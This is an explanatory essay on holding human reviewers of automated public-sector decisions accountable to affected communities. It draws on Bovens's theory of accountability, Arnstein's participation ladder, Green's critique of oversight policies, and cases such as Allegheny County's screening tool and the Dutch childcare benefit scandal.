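# How human reviewers of AI decisions can be made accountable to the communities they affect

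## Who reviews automated decisions and what it means to answer to a community

Public agencies use software to help decide who gets a visa, which benefit claims to check, which child welfare reports to follow up and where the police patrol. An automated decision system is any software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people, from a simple score to a language model. In a 2020 survey of 142 US federal agencies, cited in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), 45% used machine learning or planned to. Busuioc (2020) observed in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms in the public sector mostly inform an official who then decides. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions that a machine makes alone.

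Officials who review automated decisions should catch the software's mistakes, but it is doubtful that they can. Clyde (2021) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that reviewers take on responsibility for decisions without getting any power over them. Reviewers mostly answer to managers, and through them to auditors, ministers and judges. They rarely answer to the people who lose a visa or a benefit, and proposals to make reviewers accountable to affected communities aim to change that.

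### Three kinds of reviewer

A case reviewer is the official who sees an automated system's output on one person and decides what happens. A decision that departs from that output is an override. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses a system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk level, and the officer who then grants or refuses the visa is the case reviewer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies how this system looks from the department's side and from the applicant's.

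An appeal reviewer is the official or tribunal that re-examines a decision after the person affected contests it, and who may undo it (a reversal). The success of an appeal depends partly on what information the person can bring to it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an applicant in Australia who asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies. The request was refused on the ground that the system came from a third party and was protected intellectual property. A tribunal could still check whether the amount was right, but someone in that position would be unable to point to an error in the calculation.

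A system reviewer examines the whole system rather than single cases. Computer Weekly reported that Sweden suspended an AI system in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalised groups for benefit fraud. An appeal reviewer would have struggled to find that pattern because each claimant brings only one file. National auditors in Sweden, the Netherlands and France have also examined public-sector algorithms. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, found that such audits were still largely ad hoc.

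### What accountability requires

In everyday use, "accountable" can mean honest, fair, open or merely competent. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought the word had become useless for checking anything, so he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

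Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens holds that consequences must at least be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from giving out information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress.

Suppose a caseworker checks childcare benefit claims using software like the Dutch tax authorities' risk classification model, which scored applications by the risk that they were inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The software flags one claim as probable fraud, and the caseworker accepts the flag and stops the payments. Bovens's definition of accountability has seven elements, each of which requires something specific of this caseworker.

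1. *A relationship between actor and forum.* Some identifiable party must stand across from the caseworker. A supervisor qualifies. "The public" does not, until somebody in particular can act for it.
2. *An obligation.* The duty can be informal, but the caseworker cannot be free to skip it. A friendly visit to a claimants' group, at a time of the agency's choosing, falls short.
3. *Explaining and justifying.* "The score was high" is information. A justification would set out what in the file supported the score. Busuioc adds that there are two things to account for here: how the system arrived at its output, which the caseworker usually cannot explain, and what part the output played in the decision, which only the caseworker can.
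4. *Conduct.* The caseworker answers for their own acts, such as whether they read the whole file or asked the parent for a missing document. The choice of data for the model was somebody else's conduct.
5. *Questions.* The forum can ask, for instance, whether the caseworker would have stopped the payments without the flag.
6. *Judgement.* The forum can conclude that accepting the flag was wrong.
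7. *Possible consequences.* These run from a reprimand to bad publicity, and Bovens also counts a forum's power to block or amend the decision.

### Where the chain runs

The caseworker's usual forum is the supervisor. The supervisor answers to the head of the agency, the head to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters at election time. Everyone in the middle of this chain is both a forum for the level below and an actor who answers to the level above. Bovens points out that only voters and frontline officials have a single role, since voters always receive accounts and frontline officials always give them. He adds that junior officials in this arrangement do not appear before outside forums, because the minister or director takes the blame for them. The chain therefore gives the parent a vote every few years but no way to question the caseworker,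 and a visa applicant abroad does not have even the vote.

Courts are outside this pyramid, but they also tend not to reach the caseworker. Legal forums often hold the organisation as a whole to account, so they don't have to work out which official did what. Bovens calls that difficulty the problem of many hands, and automation worsens it by adding more contributors to a decision. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical reading of the Canadian government's AI register, public-sector algorithms often shift discretion among frontline workers, software and the administrative hierarchy without removing it. The parent may win in court without anyone asking the caseworker why the flag seemed right.

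Accountability to the affected person usually fails at the third element, explanation. The person receives a letter with some information but no justification they could test. When Canadian immigration officers began to use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses visa files, immigration lawyers complained that refusals came from standard templates and gave reasons that seemed disconnected from the evidence applicants had sent in. Das and colleagues then looked at Reddit discussions among applicants and found them comparing outcomes with strangers to guess at the criteria. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and the study does not show how officers decided. But it is good evidence that people with a strong reason to understand a decision could not do so from what the department gave them.

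The person who bore the error can start an appeal and raise questions, but the appeal reviewer is the forum that judges the answer and can reverse the decision. The account usually comes from the agency as a body.

When a harmful decision does have consequences for officials, they can fall on people far removed from the reviewer who handled the case. The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government, a severe form of political accountability, but only after the harm was done. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) sees a general mismatch, with residents taking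 their grievances to elected officials even though the priorities that produced the outcome entered the system much earlier, when someone designed and authorised it.

### Being informed, being heard and having power

Agencies often respond to such complaints by publishing more. Publication helps because a forum needs information to ask questions, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public registers of algorithms, treats transparency as a precondition of accountability. Bovens agrees but argues that transparency is not enough, because a document on a website isn't addressed to anyone in particular and nobody has to answer questions about it. Canada is a fair test because its government publishes a good deal. For the visa system, it released an impact assessment (a scored questionnaire that places a system in one of four impact levels) and a peer review by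 the National Research Council, but applicants were still left guessing. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), an earlier study of Canada's AI register used the phrase "visibility without contestability".

What agencies publish also matters. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the right account of a system depends on its audience, and that most people have little interest in how a model works. They want to know what the system is for, what role it plays and what happens to people as a result. An agency can publish its source code without making any of this clear.

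Bovens separates participation from accountability by timing. Consultation lets people give their views before a policy is made, whereas accountability concerns what someone has already done. He admits that the distinction is less clear in practice, because people who expect to be questioned adjust their conduct in advance.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Sherry Arnstein, 1969) is the standard guide to assessing participation. Arnstein drew on her time as an adviser to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and ranked participation by how much power it gave to the people she called "have-nots". The right-hand column below uses illustrative examples, which are not Arnstein's, to show how her rungs could apply to a benefit agency that flags claims for fraud.

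| Rung | What happens | For fraud flags, this might be |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to win support | A claimants' panel that exists to endorse the system |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat participants as the problem | A course on filling in forms for wrongly flagged parents |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A leaflet and a register entry |
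| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views and promise nothing | A survey or a public hearing |
| 5. Placation | A few people get seats, and officials keep the decision | Two claimants on an advisory panel |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Joint agreement before the flagging threshold moves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold a majority or a veto | A claimants' body that can halt the system |
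| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A claimants' body that runs the reviews |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder non-participation and rungs three to five tokenism. On the tokenism rungs, people may speak and officials may listen, but nothing obliges the officials to act. She describes a meeting in New Haven at which officials presented a finished funding proposal to angry residents and then called for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. Philadelphia stood higher on the ladder. Residents there forced the city to give their organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for its own staff. The programme's staff could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences, though the council kept a final veto under federal law. Arnstein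 warns that the ladder simplifies, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that the same measure, such as hiring local people, can belong on any rung depending on the motive.

Most efforts at participation in AI go no further than informing or consulting people, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership found a similar pattern in algorithmic impact assessments. Early advocates of these assessments wanted affected people to help define the harms, but most agencies ended up using the assessments to evaluate themselves internally.

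A community can have power on Arnstein's ladder or accountability in Bovens's sense without having the other. The Philadelphia residents had power over plans in advance. A similar arrangement for fraud detection could let claimants help decide what the software looks for while no caseworker ever explains a decision to them. A panel with no say over the software could still question caseworkers about closed files, judge their answers and refer the worst to a disciplinary body. An agency that claims to answer to its community therefore has to provide both power and accountability, and sharing power over plans is not enough. Bovens was cautious about the client panels of his day, where there was often no possibility of judgement or sanction. But he also notes that the consequences can come from another body, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament presses the minister. By that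 reasoning, a community panel without formal powers can still be a forum if some other body reliably acts on its findings.

### Who the affected community is

The community affected by a system consists of the people it decides about, those it wrongly passes over, and the families and neighbourhoods that live with the results. These people can want opposite things. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system produces risk scores to support child welfare screening. A parent investigated because of a wrong score has reason to want a higher threshold for investigation, while the grandmother of a child the screeners passed over has reason to want a lower one. In benefit fraud detection, a wrongly flagged claimant and a taxpayer worried about false claims disagree about where to set the threshold. Residents of a heavily patrolled street may also disagree with each other.

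Arnstein also wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that she grouped them only because each side tends to see the other that way. A federal staff study of Model Cities in 1968 found that the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed, the young and the very poor.

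Dong and colleagues measured one such division, between people who claim welfare and people who do not. In three studies with 3,249 participants in the US and UK, they asked how much accuracy people would give up for faster decisions by AI. The first study used a scale where 0 meant a definite preference for a public servant and 100 a definite preference for the AI. On average, American claimants were 5.9 points less willing to use the AI than non-claimants, and British claimants were 5.7 points less willing. The gap is modest, and many claimants must have agreed with many non-claimants.

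Non-claimants asked to predict claimants' answers overestimated their willingness by 6.4 points in the US, and by 4.2 points in the UK, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, or had claimed other benefits in the past, did not guess measurably better.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed roughly half the weight that non-claimants did. They also gave accuracy about 9% less weight, whereas many advocates would expect them to weigh wrongful rejections more heavily. An agency that set its system by a general opinion survey would accept more errors, which fall on claimants, for speed that claimants do not much want. The studies used hypothetical choices, and none covers people whom a system misses.

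### The case for and the case against

The first reason to tie reviewers to communities is that the people who bear an error often know something about it that officials do not. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a cheque. Both sides then agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Dong and colleagues likewise found that people outside the affected group misjudged it even when money depended on their guesses.

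Reviewers also need a motive to correct mistakes. A supervisor who reviews a wrongly stopped payment loses nothing if the mistake stands, while the family loses its income. Elections are supposed to put pressure on the supervisor through elected officials, and in Arnstein's account, Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended city councils as representative of the community. Adam Walinsky, whom she quotes, replied with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York. The area had 450,000 people, as many as Cincinnati, but was lost among the city's eight million, and it took a lawsuit to win its first member of Congress in 1968. The people an automated system wrongly flags are generally fewer and more scattered.

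Supporters of this argument tend to overlook errors that the affected people can't see. A family that loses a benefit knows it, but a child whom a screening tool passes over, or an eligible person whom no one contacted, may not know that a system was involved and so cannot object at a meeting. If pressure on reviewers depends on knowledge and motive, it will come mostly from people who can see the error in their own case, and reviewers may reduce wrongful flags by missing more people who needed attention.

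The argument against making reviewers answer to a community is that it threatens their impartiality. A benefits officer should apply the eligibility rules to each claimant whether or not the neighbours approve, and an unpopular claimant has the most to lose from an officer who needs local goodwill. Arnstein lists objections to community control that include incompatibility with merit systems and professionalism, cost, the splintering of public services and the risk that opportunists from within the community take over. She says these points are "not to be taken lightly", but sets against them the conviction of community-control advocates that every other remedy had failed. Bovens makes a more technical argument, that legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed standards. Community groups often do not form a clearly bounded forum with agreed criteria,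 and an official who answers to several forums may face incompatible verdicts on one decision.

Whether answering to a community compromises a reviewer's impartiality depends on what the reviewer must answer for. It does if the community can punish a caseworker for ruling against a popular claimant. The risk is far smaller if the caseworker must show that they read the file, tested the automated flag and gave reasons that fit the evidence, because impartial officials should be able to show that to anyone. However, this kind of accountability doesn't cover outcomes, so a caseworker can follow every step properly and still pass on the errors of a badly designed system.

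The strength of the objection also depends on the reviewer. It is strongest for the appeal reviewer, who decides one person's legal rights. It is weakest for the system reviewer, because eligibility law doesn't settle how many wrongful accusations a government should accept to catch one more fraud, and the people who would be wrongly accused have an obvious claim to be heard on that question. Case reviewers fall in between, and the dispute about them is largely factual. It concerns whether community forums find errors that supervisors miss, and whether officials who expect to face a forum judge more carefully or just tell it what it wants to hear.

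## Whether reviewers have the power to answer for their decisions

Before a forum questions a caseworker about a stopped payment, it has to establish whether the caseworker could have let the payment continue. If managers expect staff to accept every flag, or leave them no time to open the file, the caseworker has nothing to justify, and whoever arranged the work that way owes the explanation.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, borrow a list of four things a human overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, write of capacities, information and authority. These lists mostly describe the state of a person, which outsiders can rarely inspect.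 Outsiders can more easily obtain forms, staffing figures and disciplinary rules, which can show whether a reviewer has authority to depart from the system's output, enough time, information beyond the output itself, and protection from penalty for overriding it. A reviewer needs all four, because even an officer with full authority and plenty of time can't correct a score if the score is all they see.

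### Authority, information and protection

Baum and Laux separate two positions that people often confuse when they talk about a "human in the loop". With a gate, nothing happens until the person acts, as when a visa officer has to sign a refusal. With a switch, the system's decision takes effect unless someone steps in. If payments stopped automatically two days after a flag unless a caseworker objected, for example, the caseworker's absence would have the same effect as approval. A gate doesn't guarantee authority either, since Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become.

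Reviewers lack authority when the screen only lets them accept the AI's decision, or when a supervisor has to approve each override and usually refuses. A very low override rate is a warning sign, though an accurate system would also have a low rate.

Agencies often give reviewers an explanation of how the system reached its score, but the evidence that these explanations help is poor. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a 2022 article by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, cites studies in which explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and some in which explanations made people trust wrong predictions more. Reviewers gain more from material that the system did not produce, such as a claimant's own documents or a phone call to a parent. Reviewers who lack such material tend to write reasons that repeat the score or that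 would fit any applicant, a complaint Canadian lawyers made about visa refusals.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements people form independently from those they form through the machine, and a reviewer's value as a check often depends on which kind they make. Agencies can ask reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the score, and Green cites experiments in which this step improved the result.

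Penalties for overriding seldom take the form of a rule. More often, overriding is just more work, requiring a page of writing when agreeing takes one click. Green lists Allegheny County among the places that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. This requirement usefully leaves a record that a forum could question, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. Asking for a short reason either way would keep the record without favoring agreement. Disciplinary history can also reveal a penalty, because staff will notice if an agency has punished people whose overrides went wrong but never anyone who accepted a bad flag.

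### Six minutes a case

The time test is simple arithmetic. If a fraud team has 20 staff hours to review 200 flagged claims, a caseworker has six minutes per case and must use them to open the file, compare the documents with the flag, decide and record the decision.

Six minutes per claim might be enough if most flags concern a missing signature. But if a proper reading takes 20 minutes, the team can read 60 files, and the other 140 claimants have a reviewer in name only. Caseworkers might sensibly spend two minutes on every claim to pick out the doubtful ones. That uses 400 minutes and leaves 800, enough to give 44 claims the further 18 minutes that a full reading needs. Someone should then be able to explain how the caseworkers chose those 44.

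Caseworkers have to write up their overrides in the same hours they use to read flags. If each override needs 15 minutes of writing, a caseworker who overrides 20 of the 200 flags spends five of the 20 hours on it, which leaves an average of four and a half minutes to read each flag. The most careful caseworker will then look slowest to a manager who counts closed cases.

An outsider can test whether reviewers have enough time by comparing the staff hours per case with the time a trained person takes to read a typical file without the AI system. An agency that has never measured that reading time cannot know whether its reviewers can properly review their cases.

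Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's typical mistakes or for borderline marks, and some concentrated on the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The study involved only four small groups and aimed to design better screens, not to count missed errors. But it suggests that reviewers without enough time will choose for themselves which decisions to check, and that some of their choices will do nothing to protect the people most likely to be harmed by a mistake.

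### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child welfare office. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green found that none of those seven defined such input precisely.

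Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions readily depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not eliminate it. Green also sees a structural problem, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction unaided.

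The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it reassures the public about systems that are no safer than before, and moves responsibility from the agency's leaders to its frontline staff. Green cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion is little protection against a bad score.

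He would put the burden on the agency instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is appropriate, given how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has been in tests. Officials should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. When a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can decide with little human involvement, and too much involvement could make the results worse.

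An agency that wants staff and software to work together would have to provide evidence that the staff can oversee the software. Green suggests running experiments before launch, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides afterward. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the plan.

The survey is reliable on what the policies contain. The claim that oversight fails rests on separate research, much of which used simulated tasks with laypeople. Green says such experiments reveal only some of what experts do, and he calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight.

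Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, report that Vaccaro and colleagues compared results from over a hundred studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger partner, but when it wasn't, the combination did better than either alone. Human review can still be useful in the first case, because an official working with AI may do worse than the AI alone but better than an unaided official. But reviewers may help most with weak systems, which Green thinks agencies should be slowest to adopt.

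A forum should be careful about what it blames a reviewer for. A caseworker who missed an error that most people would miss has not necessarily done anything wrong, but one who had the file and the time to read it and did not open it is at fault, however well the average reviewer performs.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Defenders of human review can point to Allegheny County's child welfare office as an exception. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool analyses county records about the people involved and produces a risk score. Call screeners and their supervisors use the score, alongside their own experience, to decide whether to open an investigation ("screen in" the report), refer the family to services or offer something less intrusive. According to the county's page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it started in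 August 2016 and was the first of its kind in child welfare. The county lists community engagement among the steps before launch, though Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, place the obstacles to community influence earlier, in procurement and design.

It is unclear what the score measures. The county describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, while Green describes it as the likelihood that the child will be removed from home in that time. These overlap, but removal is an official decision, and a family can lose a child for reasons other than the harm the child would have suffered. A screener who mistakes a forecast of removal for a forecast of harm will give the score too much weight, so a fair first question for a screener would be what the score measures.

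In 2019 documents that Green quotes, the county defended the tool by saying that supervisors had "full discretion" over screening decisions, and that the tool had few if any unintended bad effects because workers were willing to use their own judgement. Green treats this defence as an example of his second flaw. But he also cites De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), who found that the staff overrode many erroneous scores. He contrasts this with a study from another setting in which algorithmic errors made expert judgements worse.

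De-Arteaga and colleagues found that officials can catch a system's mistakes in real work, which one would not expect from much of the laboratory research. But they studied one office in the tool's early years, and different staff with a different caseload might not do the same. The county's evaluations are also old. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, reported in 2018 on how the tool had changed screeners' work, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford reported in 2019 on accuracy, disparities and workload. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, two ethicists the county consulted, judged the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than what came before.

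The county says it still uses the tool, and it has advised other places that are considering similar tools. The Associated Press reported that the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over concerns that it could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities. As of April 2026, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, did not know whether the inquiry was continuing but doubted that it was.

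Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their baby to a doctor because she was refusing her bottle. A medical professional reported them, and a foster family later gained legal custody. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Their 2024 lawsuit alleges that Allegheny County CYF conspired to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. In spring 2026 a federal judge allowed it to go ahead, WPXI reported in *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*.

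According to NCCPR, the family's lawyers say that a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." No court has ruled on whether that happened. If it did, the caseworker gave a reason that the parents could not question and that the caseworker probably could not have defended. It would also mean that a score meant for sorting incoming calls had been used in a custody decision.

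### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. Green recounts that representatives of the three companies behind the technology then blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", said that facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had since faced discipline. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

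Madeleine Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. Case reviewers can easily end up in this position because their names are on the decisions.

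The four-part test can distinguish a crumple zone from ordinary fault. Nothing in Green's account suggests that the Detroit detective lacked the authority to doubt the match, and anyone who looked properly could have seen the error, so some blame seems fair. But the detective could not control the decision to use a system with that error rate in a majority-Black city, where many people had objected to it. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility and are the people to hold accountable.

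That conclusion can be taken too far. If only the institution answers, an officer who never looked at the photograph can blame the software and the chief, much as the chief blamed the officer. It is better to make both answerable, the reviewer for conduct in the case and the agency for the conditions the reviewer worked under. Each part of the test identifies who in the agency is responsible for those conditions: whoever wrote the override rules, set the caseload, decided what appears on the screen or runs the disciplinary process. A reviewer who says "I had six minutes" has then given a proper account, and the forum next questions the manager who set that limit.

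When responsibility is shared, everyone may blame everyone else, as Bovens's problem of many hands would predict. Asking separate questions about each party reduces that risk, because it is clear, for example, that a reviewer did not set the caseload or that a vendor did not leave a file unopened. The Hackneys have sued the county as well as three caseworkers and three supervisors.

### What the law counts as real review

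Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Green points out that the article does not apply to most high-stakes public systems, because a person already makes the final decision, and that its wording gives agencies a reason to add a human who merely approves the system's output.

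Regulators have tried to close that gap. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory group of data protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight had to be more than "a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise held that officials who rubber-stamp an output do not provide enough oversight. Both expect reviewers to have the competence and authority to disagree and to weigh all the relevant information. Both also warn that if people agree with the algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated. UK legislation passed in 2025 uses "meaningful human involvement" as its test.

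Wilson and colleagues doubt that much of this helps the people concerned. They argue that almost any human involvement takes a system outside the GDPR's protection, and that the public then learns little about what the human does. This overstates the legal effect, because the GDPR's rules outside Article 22 still apply to personal data whoever decides. The claim is fair for Article 22 itself where nobody tests whether the human involvement is real.

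The EU's Court of Justice has made the evasion harder. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux note. A later signature by a human may therefore not be enough to make the decision a human one. If benefits officers routinely followed a fraud score, a claimant could argue that the score was the decision and the officers' approval a formality. The ruling concerned credit scores, and how far its reasoning applies to public agencies depends on how much weight officials give the output in practice. Override rates and minutes spent per case are evidence of that weight.

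The EU AI Act regulates the oversight that high-risk systems must have. It places duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses it. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) explains that a public body may be both if it builds a classifier on a bought-in model. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so they must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, guard against their own tendency to defer to it, and override it or intervene. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

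These duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), amendments delayed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The two articles cover the authority and information parts of the four-part test well. "Support" could be read to include time, but neither article sets a minimum or protects reviewers from penalties for overriding the AI. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that they identify training and guidance without establishing whether organisations have the staff, time or expertise to carry out particular checks. An agency could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 26 with a trained and authorised official who has six minutes per file. Communities that want to know whether reviewers can check decisions properly will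 have to ask for the caseload figures themselves.

### When software picks the cases or condenses the file

The test so far applies only to cases that have reached a reviewer. In New York City, the Administration for Children's Services has used predictive scores since 2018 and now has six algorithms. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a hostile account of the programme, reports the agency's position that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and make no final decisions.

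But choosing which cases get a closer look also determines which do not. No official decides against a closer look at a child far down the list, so the only person to question about that child is whoever designed the ranking.

The size of the review queue can depend on technical choices that managers may not know about. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament into policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. All eight had similar accuracy when compared with human coders' labels, between 68.2% and 70.3%. She then supposed that a person would review any output from each version with a confidence score below 0.99. That rule would send 0.9% of one version's outputs to review and 41.0% of another's. At six minutes per output, a reviewer would need about one hour for the first queue and 49 hours for the second.

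The version that flagged only 0.9% of its outputs had a short review queue, but the outputs that skipped review were 68.7% accurate, barely better than the 68.5% for all its outputs. Yorke's default version flagged 36.0%, and its unflagged outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. The rule filtered out many errors under one set-up and almost none under the other, yet an agency could truthfully have told the public in both cases that "a human reviews uncertain outputs". On 191 questions, all eight versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coders', so sending a person only the questions on which the versions disagreed would have missed all 191.

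Yorke tested a single model on a task that affected nobody's benefits, and she did not observe any reviewers. In some versions, her method may also have read the confidence score too early, before the model had reached its final answer. The spread of results is still a good reason to ask an agency who set the review threshold, on which configuration, and whether anyone has checked a sample of what the rule lets through. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person who sets such limits in advance exercises a distinct kind of control, over the conditions for every later decision. That person has power over far more cases than any caseworker and rarely appears before a forum.

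Other tools shorten each case file instead of reducing the number of cases in the queue. Canada's Chinook already condenses visa applications into a spreadsheet, and language models can summarize a long case history in a page. A manager could present this as the solution to reviewers' lack of time, since a reviewer can read a page in six minutes.

It creates an information problem in its place. The reviewer now depends on the software for both the score and the facts needed to check it, and cannot notice that a document is missing if they never knew it existed. A summary's wording can also affect the reviewer's judgment. NCCPR describes an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read a summary of the same family's case, written in the voice of either a professional filing a report or a family member. The facts were identical, but the caseworkers who read the professional version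 reached more negative conclusions about the family. People wrote those summaries, so the experiment is not evidence about any particular AI tool. But software that writes summaries in the style of official records would presumably reproduce the same slant in every file it handled.

Reviewers who work from summaries need the original documents one click away and enough time to use them. A log of how often they open the originals before deciding against someone would let outsiders check whether reviewers use them.

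## How being answerable changes a reviewer's judgement

A caseworker with the file, the time and the authority to reject a bad flag may still accept it without checking it. Psychologists have tested whether people take more care when they expect to explain themselves, typically by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements and comparing them with participants who were not told this. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments in 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016.

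Researchers call the expectation of having to explain oneself "felt accountability". It is a weaker form of accountability than the relation Bovens describes, because participants in an experiment only have to expect questions, and the experiment can end before anyone asks one. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, which reports an experiment on professional regulators, says the most common effect of felt accountability is that people take longer to decide. People can take longer without deciding better. Of the earlier experiments, 83% took place in laboratories, mostly with students, and only a handful involved an automated aid.

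### Missed problems and wrong instructions

People who work with an automated aid are more prone to two kinds of mistake than people who work without one. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip on a claim that the software passed. A commission error happens when someone follows the aid's wrong instruction although better information was available, as when a caseworker stops a payment because the software flagged it, even though the claimant's documents contradict the flag.

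Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured how often people wrongly rely on an automated aid when nobody has told them that they will have to explain themselves. She gave 80 students a simplified flying task, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that told them when to act, and she warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to flag six of the task's 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students obeyed 3.92 times on average. One student never obeyed a wrong instruction, while 23.1% obeyed all six.

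The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. An agency that compared total accuracy would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but it could easily miss that its staff had become much worse at catching the aid's mistakes, the one thing it needed them for. The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not fail because they thought too highly of it. Warning staff that software makes mistakes, which is a large part of most training, may therefore do little by itself.

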